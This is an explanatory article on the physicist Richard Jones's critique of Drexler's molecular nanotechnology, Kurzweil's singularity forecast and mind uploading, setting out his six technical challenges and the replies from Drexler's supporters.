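# Richard Jones's critique of molecular nanotechnology and the singularity

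## Who is Richard Jones, and which predictions was he answering?

Richard A. L. Jones is a British polymer physicist who has argued since the early 2000s against two linked predictions about technology. In the 1980s, the American engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed that people would learn to build objects atom by atom, using tiny rigid machines controlled by software. His plan is called molecular nanotechnology, after the nanometre, a billionth of a metre. In 2005, the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil forecast that molecular nanotechnology and artificial intelligence would together bring about the singularity, a point at which machines surpass human intelligence, improve themselves repeatedly and make the future unforeseeable. Jones holds that Drexler's plan breaks no physical law but takes the wrong lessons from biology, and that Kurzweil's forecast depends on that plan as well as on progress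 in AI.

### A physicist of soft materials

In the abstract of his inaugural lecture at the University of Manchester, which he posted on his blog, Soft Machines, Jones calls himself an experimental polymer physicist. Polymers are the long, chain-like molecules that make up plastics, proteins and DNA. His example is a thin film of mixed polymers. When the film separates, the surfaces on either side of it affect the result, and in some circumstances it divides into two layers, a good structure for an organic solar cell. The experimenter chooses the ingredients and the conditions, and the layers form on their own. Someone who has spent a career on materials like that will probably have some doubts about a plan to place atoms one at a time.

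Before Manchester, Jones was at the University of Sheffield. By 2015 he was both professor of physics and pro-vice-chancellor for research and innovation there, according to *Richard Jones on My Critique of Transhumanist/Singularitarian Futurisms* (2015), a post on the blog Amor Mundi. The Royal Society elected him a fellow in 2006. Danaylov records in *Richard Jones on Against Transhumanism* (2016) that Jones was senior strategic adviser for nanotechnology from 2007 to 2009 to the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, which distributes British public money for research in those fields. Oxford University Press published his book *Soft Machines: Nanotechnology and Life* in 2004, and the blog of the same name began that year. American Scientist (2005) reviewed the book the following spring.

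Jones had a stake in the debate, because he had a rival approach to recommend. At Sheffield he was trying to build nanoscale robots modelled on biology, for jobs such as delivering drugs inside the body, as he described in an interview for Robohub's *Soft machines with Richard Jones* (2009). This work also gave him first-hand knowledge of the practical difficulties. His alternative to Drexler's plan, soft nanotechnology, would use molecular devices that work as cells do, by self-assembly and by molecules that change shape.

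Jones's relations with supporters of molecular nanotechnology were friendlier than the titles of his later essays suggest. In 2005 the Foresight Institute, which Drexler had founded to promote nanotechnology, invited Jones to San Francisco to explain why he thought the field should look more like biology. In *The enduring appeal of superintelligence, superabundance, and eternal life* on Soft Machines, he recalls a cordial reception and some discomfort at being among a large congregation whose beliefs he did not share. The audience included dot-com millionaires, senior figures from the defence world and "the odd congressman". The institute also summarised his position on its blog, Nanodot, in *What kind of nanomachines will advanced nanotechnology use?* Jones calls Drexler "interestingly wrong" and thinks the American scientific establishment treated him unfairly.

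### What Drexler proposed

Most of what companies and laboratories call nanotechnology has little to do with Drexler's ideas. In a 2004 Physics World article, Jones tried to clear up the confusion by dividing nanotechnology into three kinds. Incremental nanotechnology improves ordinary materials by controlling their fine structure, as when manufacturers stiffen a plastic with nanoscale clay particles. Evolutionary nanotechnology makes small working devices, such as sensors built on carbon nanotubes. Radical nanotechnology was his term for Drexler's goal of sophisticated machines that operate with atomic precision. Jones thought that goal worth pursuing but disagreed with Drexler about how to reach it.

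Drexler had studied at MIT under Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research. He set out the vision for general readers in *Engines of Creation* (1986) and the engineering in *Nanosystems* (1992). The machines in the later book look like scaled-down factory equipment. Jones (2008), in *Rupturing The Nanotech Rapture*, compares their basic parts, rigid cogs and gears, to the pieces of a Lego set. Nanoscale electric motors would drive the machines, gears would carry the power to where it was needed, and computers made of levers and gears instead of transistors would process information. Drexler wanted the strongest and stiffest materials available, which in practice meant diamondoid, a family of diamond-like forms of carbon.

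The central operation is mechanosynthesis, which means making chemical bonds by mechanically pressing reactive molecules into chosen positions. In ordinary chemistry, vast numbers of molecules drift in a fluid and react when they happen to collide in the right orientation. The chemist can change the temperature, the solvent or the catalyst, but does not steer individual collisions. In mechanosynthesis, a machine would carry one reactive fragment to a particular site on the workpiece, push until a bond formed there, and then fetch another. A list of positions and fragments would be a complete recipe for the object, so anyone with the list, the machine and the raw materials could make it. Jones sums up the ambition as reducing material things to "the status of software".

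Drexler's best argument that molecular nanotechnology could work came from living cells. The ribosome, a molecular machine found in every cell, reads a strand of messenger RNA and joins amino acids in the order that the strand specifies, which is already a kind of manufacturing under software control. Other proteins act as motors, or as gates that let some molecules through a membrane and keep others out. Cells prove that complex molecular machinery is possible. Drexler also reasoned that engineers with diamond and rational design should do far better than evolution, which had only soft, unpromising materials and no foresight. Jones accepts that cells prove such machinery is possible but rejects Drexler's second conclusion, arguing that evolution has fitted life very closely to the odd physics of the nanoscale.

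### Why the machines had to copy themselves

Placing single atoms was not fantasy even when Drexler was writing. In 1989 Don Eigler of IBM used a scanning tunnelling microscope, an instrument with an extremely fine needle, to spell out the company's logo in xenon atoms. The trouble is the number of atoms in anything big enough to be useful. Jones takes the example of a replacement pancreas. A human cell contains about 10¹⁴ atoms and a pancreas at least 80 billion cells, so the organ has roughly

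10¹⁴ × 8 × 10¹⁰ = 8 × 10²⁴ atoms.

Jones says only that building the pancreas with a microscope tip would take "a very long time". At one atom a second, a single tip would need about 2.5 × 10¹⁷ years, or some 18 million times the age of the universe. Even a tip a million times faster would need about 18 times the age of the universe, so the scheme would require many tips working side by side. Finishing the pancreas in a day at one atom a second would take about 9 × 10¹⁹ of them.

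No workshop could make that many tools one after another. Drexler's answer was the assembler, a hypothetical nanoscale machine that places atoms or molecules where a program directs and can build copies of itself. One assembler makes a second, the two make four, and after 67 doublings there are about 1.5 × 10²⁰. If each doubling took an hour, they would all be ready in under three days. The idea is less strange than it sounds, since cells also multiply by doubling, and 37 doublings of a single cell give more cells than Jones's pancreas contains. The calculation ignores nearly all the difficulties, such as supplying the machines with raw material, removing their heat, catching their mistakes and coordinating them. But it shows why self-copying was so prominent in the early discussion. Without some form of exponential growth, atom-by-atom construction could only make things about as small as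 a logo spelled out in atoms.

Drexler himself described the worst case, in which self-copying machines don't stop. They feed on whatever they find in the environment and, as University of Toronto Magazine retells it, chew up every living thing on Earth and leave a "grey goo" behind. Michael Crichton took up the idea in his 2002 novel *Prey*, and for some years it was what many people feared most about nanotechnology.

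By 2004 Drexler had declared, in work with Chris Phoenix that Jones's Physics World article mentions, that molecular nanotechnology did not need self-replicating machines after all. The newer design was a factory in which countless small, fixed production lines would each repeat one elementary operation. Jones likens it to Henry Ford's mass production. The change answered the grey goo fear fairly well, because machines fixed in place cannot escape and consume the environment. But the factory would still need an astronomical number of tips, and machinery that makes more machinery remains the obvious way to get them. The new design also did not address the question Jones cared about, which was whether small rigid mechanisms of this kind would work in the first place.

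### Kurzweil's forecast as a package

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) put a date on Drexler's proposal. He expected full molecular nanotechnology around 2025, human-level machine intelligence ("strong AI") around 2029, and the singularity in 2045. In a Q&A on the book's website, he says the machine intelligence created in 2045 will be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence when he was writing. He compares the singularity to the event horizon of a black hole, beyond which an outside observer cannot see.

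Kurzweil based these dates on his claim that the power of information technology doubles about every year, which would multiply it by a thousand in ten years, a million in twenty and a billion in thirty. He estimated that matching the human brain would take about 10¹⁶ calculations a second, and that this much computing would cost around $1,000 by 2020. He thought brain scanning was improving at a similar pace, so he expected researchers to have working models of every brain region by the mid-2020s.

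Kurzweil extended the trend in computing to manufacturing because he expected everything of importance to become, in essence, information technology. He wrote that in the 2020s inexpensive table-top devices would rearrange matter at the molecular level and make almost any product on demand. Manufacturing would then be a matter of running programs, so it should improve as fast as computers do. This follows only if Drexler's machines work, and Jones, as a specialist in polymers, could comment on that part of a forecast that otherwise seemed to belong to computer scientists.

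Kurzweil also expected each technology to advance the other, and he thought either could logically come first. Molecular nanotechnology would supply faster hardware for AI. It would also supply nanobots, robots about the size of a blood cell, that could scan a working brain from inside and reveal how it computes. Superhuman AI could solve any remaining design problems in molecular nanotechnology. He thought nanotechnology would arrive a few years earlier, but his reasoning does not require that order, and a delay in nanotechnology would not by itself invalidate his date for AI.

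Kurzweil expected human-level AI in 2029 and the singularity about sixteen years later. He argued that a hundred people picked at a shopping mall would make little progress if asked to improve human intelligence, and that a machine that merely matched them would do no better. Machines would first have to reach the level of trained scientists and engineers, in large numbers and at higher speed. He expected them to spend the years between consolidating their gains on the way to superintelligence, machine intelligence far beyond that of any human.

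Many of Kurzweil's readers were drawn to what these technologies would do for their own bodies. He predicted that nanobots in the bloodstream would destroy pathogens, correct errors in DNA and reverse ageing. He cites a design by the nanotechnology theorist Robert Freitas for artificial red blood cells, which would let a person who replaced a tenth of their own cells with them sit at the bottom of a swimming pool for four hours without taking a breath. By the early 2030s, he predicted, people would be able to live without a heart, lungs or stomach. Brain-scanning nanobots would make possible mind uploading, which means running a computer simulation of a particular person's brain that behaves as that person would. Such hopes define transhumanism, the movement that aims to overcome human limits, including ageing and death, through technology. Jones (2016), in *Could We Upload A Brain To A Computer*,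 describes it as an ancient wish to escape pain, illness and death, expressed in new technological terms.

### Jones's replies, from 2004 to 2026

Jones was criticising Drexler before Kurzweil's book came out, and he widened the target by stages. His main texts on the subject are these:

- August 2004: "The future of nanotechnology", the Physics World article, on the flaws in Drexler's approach and the case for a biological one.
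- 2005: posts on Soft Machines, above all "Six Challenges for Molecular Nanotechnology", a list of practical obstacles and of the research needed to overcome them.
- June 2008: "Rupturing the Nanotech Rapture", in a special report on the singularity by the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum.
- 2014: *Your mind will not be uploaded*, on Soft Machines, the longest of his essays on the brain.
- January 2016: the e-book *Against Transhumanism*, subtitled "the delusion of technological transcendence".
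- Between late 2025 and June 2026: two more posts on Soft Machines. *The enduring appeal of superintelligence, superabundance, and eternal life* reviews *More Everything Forever*, Adam Becker's book on the beliefs of Silicon Valley's richest men. It was followed by *The slow road to digital matter*, which asks why molecular nanotechnology had not arrived on Kurzweil's schedule.

The 54-page e-book, *Against Transhumanism*, is the text that people cite most readily, but its date can mislead because the material is older. Jones introduced it as an experiment in bringing together pieces he had already written, "after some light editing". Prisco (2016), in *Review of 'Against Transhumanism' by Richard Jones*, traces them to the blog and to IEEE Spectrum. The chapter on mind uploading is the 2014 post. The book therefore records what Jones had come to think over the previous decade or so, before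 anyone had seen a large language model. His two latest posts are a better guide to his view of the singularity after the recent advances in AI.

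## Why does Jones think Drexler's machines would be so hard to build?

Jones concluded that diamondoid machines would be very much harder to build than their supporters thought. He set out his position in *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems*, a set of questions and answers published on Soft Machines in December 2004. His complaints about *Nanosystems* were that nanoscale science had moved on since 1992, so some of Drexler's estimates needed revising, and that many vital components were still "black boxes", with a function but no worked-out design. He still called it a carefully written book, with no obvious errors that quickly invalidated it, and he agreed that machines can work at the level of single molecules, because cells are full of them.

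Jones's best-known article, "Rupturing the Nanotech Rapture", does not claim that tiny body-repairing robots "violate the laws of physics", though some readers will have thought it did. IEEE Spectrum used those words on its contents page when it ran the article in June 2008, and Nanowerk (2008) had already printed the line in a notice of the issue. In the Foresight Institute's *Which way(s) to advanced nanotechnology?*, a reviewer of Jones's work pointed out that the article makes no such claim and quoted a passage from his 2004 book that denies it. The difference matters because a physical impossibility would end the argument, whereas better designs or new experiments could in principle answer Jones's objections.

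### Physics in a warm, wet place

Jones starts from the conditions inside a living cell, where the machinery is a few nanometres across and surrounded by water at body temperature. Engineers compare inertia with viscosity by means of the Reynolds number, Re = ρvL/η, where ρ is the density of the fluid, v the speed of the object, L its size and η the viscosity of the fluid. For an object one micrometre long, about the size of a bacterium, moving through water at 10 micrometres a second,

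Re = (10³ × 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁶) / 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁵.

The Reynolds number, which measures inertia relative to viscosity, is around a million for a human swimmer. At 10⁻⁵, inertia hardly matters, and a tiny sphere whose motor stopped would coast for less than a hundredth of the width of an atom. Jones compares the water in a cell to thick molasses.

Water molecules also strike a small object from all sides, and the blows don't quite cancel, which produces Brownian motion. A sphere 100 nanometres across wanders roughly 3 micrometres along any given direction in a second, thirty times its own width. The same collisions make a small object's internal parts flex. Shrinking a cube from a centimetre to ten nanometres multiplies its ratio of surface to volume by a million, so the weak attractions between neighbouring molecules become very important. In Physics World, Jones predicted that a nanoscale submarine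 would probably stick to the first surface it met.

He put the contrast mathematically at a debate in Nottingham in August 2005, which survives in print as *Nanotechnology* by Scott, Jones and Moriarty (2005). Ordinary machines obey Newton's F = ma in a fairly direct way. The Langevin equation is a better guide to a molecular machine in water. With the negligible inertia left out, it reads

γv = F + ξ(t),

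where γ is a friction coefficient, F the deliberate force and ξ(t) the random force from molecular collisions. The machine drifts only while something pushes it, and at this scale the random pushes are often about as strong as the deliberate ones. Jones added a proviso that his critics and admirers both tend to forget. He was describing water at 300 K, roughly room temperature, and a high vacuum at 3 K would impose different constraints on a designer.

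Cells use these conditions to do much of their work. In self-assembly, molecules have sticky patches that match only certain partners, and Brownian motion shuffles them until the right patches meet. The roughly 55 proteins and several RNA molecules of a bacterial ribosome will assemble this way in a test tube. Muscle depends on proteins that change shape, and collisions with the surrounding water molecules drive those changes. Such machinery can also be efficient, and Jones puts the efficiency of ATP synthase, the enzyme that makes the cell's main fuel molecule, above 95%. Soft nanotechnology would use the same principles, either by borrowing biological components or by imitating them in synthetic materials.

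John Storrs Hall, chief scientist of Nanorex, a company that wrote software for simulating Drexler's machines, drew the opposite lesson from ATP synthase. The enzyme has a rotor and a shaft that transmits torque, and bacteria have propellers, while larger animals such as cats and fish have neither wheels nor propellers. Hall argued that the nanoscale must therefore be unusually well suited to mechanical engineering. Jones answered that these molecules look like machinery but are floppy and work on a different principle. He seems right, but evolution has worked only with proteins and similar materials, always in water. Its success is good evidence that soft machines work in those conditions, but rather weak evidence about diamond gears in a vacuum.

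### Six challenges

By the end of 2005 Jones had tired of the general argument. One side thought Drexler's plan too silly to discuss, and the other answered every objection by saying that the problem was already solved in *Nanosystems*. In *Six challenges for molecular nanotechnology* on Soft Machines, he listed six weak points and the research each one needed. He told a commenter to read the list as a referee's report on a $50 million proposal. He would reject the proposal, award $2 million for preliminary studies and ask the applicants to come back in two years.

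Robert Freitas and the computer scientist Ralph Merkle gave the fullest reply, in a letter to IEEE Spectrum about Jones's 2008 article. The magazine did not print the letter, so the Foresight Institute posted it. In *Research challenges for the diamondoid mechanosynthesis path to advanced nanotechnology*, Freitas and Merkle (2008) called his points "well-known research challenges, not showstoppers". The Nanofactory Collaboration, a research group they led, had been compiling a list of such challenges since 2001 and had added Jones's concerns to it. Jones answered the letter line by line in February 2009, in *Nanobots, nanomedicine, Kurzweil, Freitas and Merkle*, on Soft Machines.

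### 1. Would the parts keep their shape?

Drexler's gears and bearings are clusters of atoms in odd shapes, with strained bonds and a lot of surface. Atoms at a surface have fewer neighbours than those inside and often rearrange as a result, which physicists call reconstruction. The outer carbon of some small diamond particles, for example, turns into something like graphite. Designers assumed that a part would be stable if every atom had the right number of bonds and no bond was badly distorted. Jones wanted quantum-chemical calculations for specific machine parts, followed by simulations in which the atoms were free to react.

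Freitas and Merkle replied that most nanodiamonds do not turn to graphite if properly passivated, which means that other atoms, usually hydrogen, occupy the loose bonds at the surface. Adamantane gives their claim some support. This cage of ten carbon atoms, arranged as in diamond and coated with hydrogen, survives melting at 270°C. But Jones could point to quantum simulations from 2003 in which ideally passivated particles 1.2 and 1.4 nanometres across reconstructed even at low temperature. Designers would therefore need a calculation or an experiment to find out whether a particular diamond gear would be stable.

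Brian Wang, a supporter of Drexler's plan, thought such calculations already existed. In the comments on Soft Machines, he cited work by Freitas, Merkle and others that had taken over 10,000 hours of computational chemistry. They had simulated a tool placing pairs of carbon atoms on a diamond surface at room temperature without mishap. Wang accused Jones of moving the goalposts. Jones welcomed the work, but it dealt with the steps for building an object, whereas he had asked whether the finished rotors and cogs would be stable.

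### 2. Could anything fit tightly enough?

Heat keeps every part of a machine vibrating. If a part sits in place as though held by a spring of stiffness k_s, its typical displacement is

σ = √(kT/k_s),

where k is Boltzmann's constant and T the absolute temperature. At 300 K, kT is about 4.1 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A part with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre therefore wanders by about 0.02 nanometres, and one with a stiffness of 0.1 by about 0.2. The bond between two carbon atoms in diamond is 0.15 nanometres long. The softer part would often be over the wrong atom, while the stiffer one would usually be where the designer wanted it. This is the reasoning behind diamond, as MIT Technology Review's *It's a Small, Small, Small, Small World* explains: a nanoscale arm has to be extremely stiff to hold its position, and nothing is stiffer.

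Chris Phoenix, of the pro-Drexler Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, also argued in a comment on Soft Machines that covalent bonding is digital, because a bond either forms or does not. An atom that arrives slightly off target will still settle into the proper site, so small errors of position need not build up as the object grows. This is a good argument as long as the wobble stays well below the distance between neighbouring sites, but with a larger wobble the atom bonds firmly in the wrong place.

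Jones accepted Drexler's calculation that the tip of a molecular arm could be steady to within less than an atom's diameter, but he doubted that this was enough for a whole machine. If ten parts, each of stiffness 10, are mounted one on another, the stiffness of the chain falls to 1 and its far end wanders by 0.064 nanometres, occasionally swinging by more than the length of a bond. Existing simulations also fixed the machinery at certain points in space, whereas real mountings would shake as much as the rest of the machine. Jones wanted researchers to simulate a fairly complicated machine, including its mountings, at a realistic temperature.

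Jones worried that thermal noise would harm diamondoid motors. Freitas and Merkle replied that these motors, unlike biological ones, do not need thermal noise to run, but Jones had never said they did. A robot in the bloodstream cannot escape the noise, but a factory could roughly halve the movement by cooling its machinery with liquid nitrogen, so the objection is much weaker against manufacturing than against medicine.

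### 3. How much energy would friction waste?

Friction and permanent sticking cause many very small mechanical devices to fail. Drexler's supporters expected to avoid this by making surfaces atomically perfect and keeping out stray molecules. Jones agreed that clean diamond slides easily, but the friction estimates in *Nanosystems* were much too low where he could compare them with detailed simulations. When bonds stretch too far to behave like ideal springs, energy from the intended motion turns into random vibration, and the resulting heat would make the parts less stable. He asked supporters to apply the existing research on nanoscale friction and then simulate simple driven machines.

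Freitas and Merkle cited superlubricity, an effect in which friction almost vanishes between rigid surfaces whose atoms do not line up. Jones accepted that experiments had confirmed the effect, but objected that small machine parts at room temperature are not rigid in the way large blocks of diamond are. Hall's simulations at Nottingham had already offered some evidence on a small scale. In one, a bearing needed almost no torque once it was spinning about a billion times a second. In another, a planetary gear was over 90% efficient under the right conditions, though its elastic shafts made it ring. Hall claimed power densities a million to a billion times those of ordinary machines. At such densities, losing even a few per cent of the power would produce a great deal of heat that had to be removed. Drexler's side probably had more evidence on friction than on any other point, but nobody had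 simulated a complete machine with its cooling.

### 4. What would drive the machines?

*Nanosystems* describes an electric motor that works roughly like a Van de Graaff generator in reverse. Jones thought the design was ingenious but unfinished. The motor picks up charge when electrons tunnel across a narrow gap between two different materials. Changing the gap by 0.1 nanometres alters the current about tenfold, and heat alone moves a loosely held part further than that. If the design used any metal, the stability of the metal's surface would also be in doubt. Jones asked for an atom-by-atom design and tests of it.

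Nobody supplied one in these exchanges. Supporters suggested ways around the problem, such as driving the machinery with lasers or with nanotube pistons that would carry force in from outside. These ideas make it less likely that the whole plan depends on a single motor, but they were even less detailed than Drexler's design.

### 5. How would anything get in and out?

Diamondoid machinery would have to run in a near-perfect vacuum, because a stray molecule could react with an exposed surface and ruin it. Yet a factory must take in raw materials, and a medical robot must exchange molecules with blood. Drexler's solution was a rotor with pockets shaped to fit the desired molecule. David Forrest of the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing explained at Scott and colleagues' debate that the pockets pick up molecules from a jostling fluid on one side and deliver them in a fixed position on the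 other. Jones replied that this was only a sketch. Cells do have selective pumps, but they are flexible and make mistakes. He asked for a molecular design of a rigid pump that would admit one chosen molecule and exclude water and oxygen with 100% efficiency.

That was too much to ask. When a commenter on Soft Machines suggested a perfect filter, Jones himself replied that thermodynamics forbids complete separation by osmosis. Another supporter proposed a "six sigma" standard, which in industry means about 3.4 errors per million. At that rate, a pump that handled a million molecules a second would still let in three or four unwanted ones every second, though several pumps in series could do far better. It would be more useful to know how many unwanted molecules the machinery can tolerate, but neither side had a figure.

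Freitas and Merkle's statement that the gears would sit safely inside sealed housings assumes a working pump, as Jones pointed out. They also observed that manufacturers make many things under conditions very different from those in which they are used. Jones called this fair, but noted that a computer chip can stay sealed because only electrical signals go in and out of it. His comparison is a good argument against medical robots, but it does not justify his remark in the 2008 article that machines confined to cold and vacuum would have an economic importance of "virtually nil". Chipmakers already carry out many steps in vacuum chambers, and their customers care whether the chip works outside them.

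The outer surface of a medical robot would also be a problem, since proteins stick to almost anything. Freitas and Merkle wrote that engineers could control this stickiness and that diamond was biocompatible. Jones's argument was stronger here because he could cite measurements. Polymer coatings keep proteins off quite well in a dish but much less well in the body, which soon clears away drug capsules coated with them. Blood tolerates diamond-like films partly because albumin, a harmless protein, sticks to them first.

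### 6. How does anyone get there from here?

Drexler's supporters disagreed about how to build the machines. Freitas wanted to develop the scanning probe microscope until it could build diamond structures directly. Drexler preferred to start with soft, biological devices and use them to make harder ones. Jones could not see how anyone would get from devices that need water to devices that water would destroy, and he asked for a concrete proposal. He asked supporters to work with microscopists on the direct route. In GiveWell's *A conversation with Richard Jones on September 30, 2014* (2014), he still found the transition from soft to hard devices completely unclear but said he could not rule it out on technical grounds.

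Philip Moriarty, a physicist at Nottingham who manipulates atoms with these microscopes, had a more basic objection. In the comments on Soft Machines in December 2004, he wrote that nobody had experimentally demonstrated even one of the bond-making steps described in *Nanosystems*, and that he knew of no group trying. Forrest's best counterexample was a 1999 experiment at Cornell, in which Wilson Ho and Hyojune Lee picked up a carbon monoxide molecule with a microscope tip, carried it to an iron atom on a silver surface and released it there, where the two bonded. The experiment showed that a machine can control where a bond forms. But it took place at 13 K, used electric current to pick up and release the molecule, and made nothing like diamond, so it did not refute Moriarty's narrower claim.

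Phoenix tried to make the plan less dependent on diamond. In *Developing Molecular Manufacturing*, Phoenix (2005) argued that any of several routes might lead to molecular manufacturing, and in his comment on Jones's December 2004 post he had written that the choice of chemistry doesn't matter much for many applications. Moriarty answered that every material would bring its own surface problems. Having several routes improves the odds that one works, but someone still has to get that route's chemistry right.

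### "Zero years" of research

In 2008 Jones wrote of fifteen years of intense research. Freitas and Merkle replied that diamondoid machinery had received "zero years" of it, and that funding was only beginning. Jones answered that both men had held research jobs in the field, and that more than 1,300 papers had cited Don Eigler's work on moving atoms. Freitas and Merkle were closer to the truth on the literal point, because a few theorists do not amount to intense research and most of those 1,300 papers were about something else.

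Their claim does make slow progress weaker evidence that the machines are impossible. But it also leaves the proposal without experimental support, and Jones thought the burden of proof lay with those who promised so much. He liked to quote Laurence Eaves, a senior colleague of Moriarty's, who heard supporters insist that one difficulty after another was no showstopper and replied, "But I don't see any show-starters."

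### The American assessment of 2006

The US National Research Council, which advises the government on science, examined the question in a review of federal nanotechnology spending. Its committee heard from supporters, including Phoenix. In *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006), the committee judged self-assembly, Jones's preferred approach, feasible for making materials and simple devices. It was less encouraging about complex products, because simple self-assembly can't correct errors. This is a serious difficulty for Jones's approach, because even if each part joins correctly 99.9% of the time, an object of 1,000 parts comes out perfect only about 37% of the time, and one of 10,000 parts almost never does. Cells overcome this with additional machinery.

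The committee was cautious about Drexler's approach. Researchers had removed single hydrogen atoms from silicon and placed single phosphorus atoms in it, and the committee saw no fundamental physical barrier to patterning matter at that scale. But to make large objects, the proposed factories would have to work very fast, with very few errors and near-perfect energy efficiency. The Foresight Institute's *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing* quotes the committee's finding that there appeared to be no experiments supporting predictions of reliability. The committee called the theoretical work "visionary engineering analysis" and recommended experiments to test it.

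This was close to what Jones had asked for a year earlier, and little of it happened. In a later interview he said that Nanorex's software had led to some progress on stability, thermal noise and friction before the work stopped around 2008. He knew of no progress on the motor or the pump. James Lewis, who wrote up the interview for the Foresight Institute, was sympathetic to Drexler's goal and agreed that Jones's questions "remain largely unanswered".

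## How does Jones extend the argument to the singularity and superintelligence?

Jones extends his doubts about diamond machinery into a broader argument against the singularity. He argues that Kurzweil's forecast can no longer rely on molecular nanotechnology to give intelligent machines control over matter, that nobody now alive will have their mind uploaded, and that transhumanists believe otherwise largely because they want to. These claims need different kinds of evidence, and a reader could accept all of them and still expect machines to become far more intelligent than people.

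### The missing link between AI and matter

No computer, however intelligent, can cure a disease or construct a building by calculation alone. Kurzweil expected molecular nanotechnology to arrive around 2025 and turn a computer's designs into objects. In *The slow road to digital matter* on Soft Machines, Jones writes that nobody can doubt the "huge progress" in AI since Kurzweil's book, but that the machinery for controlling matter has not arrived. He considers political, practical and conceptual reasons for the delay.

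Many of Drexler's supporters blame politics, arguing that a conservative scientific establishment feared the idea and steered the money elsewhere. John Storrs Hall thinks a billion dollars a year for a decade would have been enough. Jones replies that proving a Nobel laureate wrong is an excellent way to make a career in science, and that a quarrel among Americans did not bind anyone in Europe, Korea, Japan or China. This is a good argument against a conspiracy but a weaker one against ordinary neglect, because funding agencies in different countries often follow the same fashions.

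The practical explanation is that Drexler and his followers underestimated the difficulties, and Jones sees little progress on the six he listed in 2005. The conceptual explanation is that they took the wrong lesson from biology. His evidence for this is the work that did advance. Ben Feringa won a share of the 2016 Nobel Prize in chemistry for molecular motors. Ned Seeman founded DNA nanotechnology, in which the sequence of each strand determines which others it will stick to, so a designer can specify a tiny structure digitally. The particles that carry messenger RNA in the Moderna and BioNTech covid vaccines also assemble themselves. These successes show that soft machines work, but they are less conclusive about rigid ones, which far fewer people have tried to make.

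Many people in Silicon Valley expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually meaning a machine with the full range of human abilities, to develop molecular nanotechnology. Jones thinks this is plausible if politics was the only obstacle, but if the design idea was wrong, he writes, "it's not clear that AI will help".

That inference leaves out the practical explanation. Meeting several of his six challenges requires better calculations and detailed designs, which a very capable AI might do well. Even if the design idea was wrong, an AI that understood the physics could abandon diamond gears and design soft machines instead. Jones's argument is therefore strongest against people who expect AI to produce Drexler's particular machines.

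AI might not need nanoscale machines to act on the world. In a comment on one of Jones's essays, a reader named Luke observed that industry already amounts to a self-replicating system, since factories make the equipment for more factories. An AI that could run them, or direct the people who do, would have considerable control over matter. Kurzweil also expected molecular nanotechnology to supply faster computers, but conventional chipmaking has supplied them so far. In his review of Becker's book, Jones calls the steady shrinking of chip components another type of nanotechnology and notes that AI depends on it.

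### Exponential growth is not enough

The word "singularity" comes from mathematics. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a chapter of Becker's book, explains it as the point where a function breaks down, usually by shooting off to infinity, and says that Kurzweil treats an exponential trend as proof that one is coming. Jones objects in *On Singularities, mathematical and metaphorical* that exponential growth never reaches infinity. If x is the level of technology and it improves by a constant fraction k each year, then

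dx/dt = kx, so x = x₀e^(kt),

which is finite at every date. A true singularity requires the fraction itself to keep rising. If it rises in proportion to x, for example, then

dx/dt = kx², so x = x₀/(1 − kx₀t),

which becomes infinite when t = 1/(kx₀). With k = 0.2 and a starting level of 1, the first equation doubles technology every three and a half years for ever. Under the second, the first doubling takes 2.5 years and the next 1.25, and the level reaches infinity at the end of year five.

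Kurzweil needs progress to speed up a great deal, though not to become literally infinite. Jones identified two opposing effects on the rate of progress. Faster computers help engineers design better chips, while smaller components make the remaining problems harder. During the industrial revolution, the rate of progress rose and then settled at a higher level. Jones wrote "We shall see" about whether true artificial intelligence would break that pattern.

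### Why Jones thinks you will not be uploaded

In *Your mind will not be uploaded* on Soft Machines, Jones is confident that no one then alive could be uploaded. He is sceptical, but less certain, about whether anyone ever could be.

An upload would have to start with a map of the brain's connections. Jones estimates that the human brain has about 100 billion neurons and between 100 and 1,000 trillion synapses, the junctions through which neurons pass signals. The thinnest fibres connecting the neurons are hundreds of nanometres across. Electron microscopes can follow such fibres only in thin slices of dead tissue, while magnetic resonance imaging works on a living brain but only shows details down to about a millimetre. When Jones wrote, researchers had mapped the nervous system of only one animal, a worm with some 300 neurons. They have since mapped the brain of an adult fruit fly, which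 has about 140,000 neurons.

Jones expects a map of a human brain within decades, but it would come from a dead brain and would leave out the brain's electrical state and what its molecules were doing. Kurzweil was relying on brain-scanning nanobots to supply that information, so this part of his forecast depends directly on the nanotechnology that Jones doubts.

Simulating the brain would be harder still. Engineers can simulate a phone's processor without tracking its atoms, even though no two processors are identical at that scale. Transistors have clear thresholds, so a voltage slightly above or below the intended value still counts as a one. Designers chose parts that behave this way so that they could describe the whole chip as logic. This separation of logic from physical detail is called the digital abstraction layer, and Jones sees no reason to expect one in a brain, which evolved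 without a designer. The brain also changes physically as it works, because learning alters the strength of synapses and the connections between neurons.

Jones treats the molecule as the brain's basic unit of computation. A protein can act as a logic gate. When a small molecule binds to it, the protein changes shape and starts or stops making a product that may switch another protein on or off. Dennis Bray described such circuits in a 1995 paper. They let a single cell swim towards food without neurons, and neurons evolved from cells that already processed information in this way.

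If Jones is right, comparing the number of neurons in a brain with the number of transistors in a computer is badly misleading. In a Soft Machines review of *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson's book about a society of uploaded minds, he calls such comparisons wrong by "multiple orders of magnitude". A human cell contains billions of protein molecules, so by a rough count 100 billion neurons contain at least 10²⁰ of them, or a hundred thousand for every synapse even on the higher estimate of the number of synapses. Hanson's uploads also learn and change, so a simulation would need both a snapshot of the brain and a molecular model of how it develops.

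Defenders of brain emulation, the simulation of a whole brain, can reasonably reply that evolution has produced at least one nearly digital system without a designer, the genetic code, and that many neurons fire all-or-nothing pulses once their voltage crosses a threshold. Brownian motion disturbs every protein in the brain, yet people keep memories for decades, so the brain probably averages over large numbers of molecules rather than depending on the exact state of each one. A simulation might then need only the averages. A reader recommended the roadmap for brain emulation published by the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford. Jones answered in the comments on *Does transhumanism matter?* that he had read it, and that it acknowledged some of the problems he raised but dismissed them too quickly.

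The averaging argument makes it doubtful that a simulation must follow every molecule. It gives less support to the hope of uploading a person soon, because the averages differ from synapse to synapse and change with experience. Someone would still have to measure or infer them for hundreds of trillions of synapses in one particular brain.

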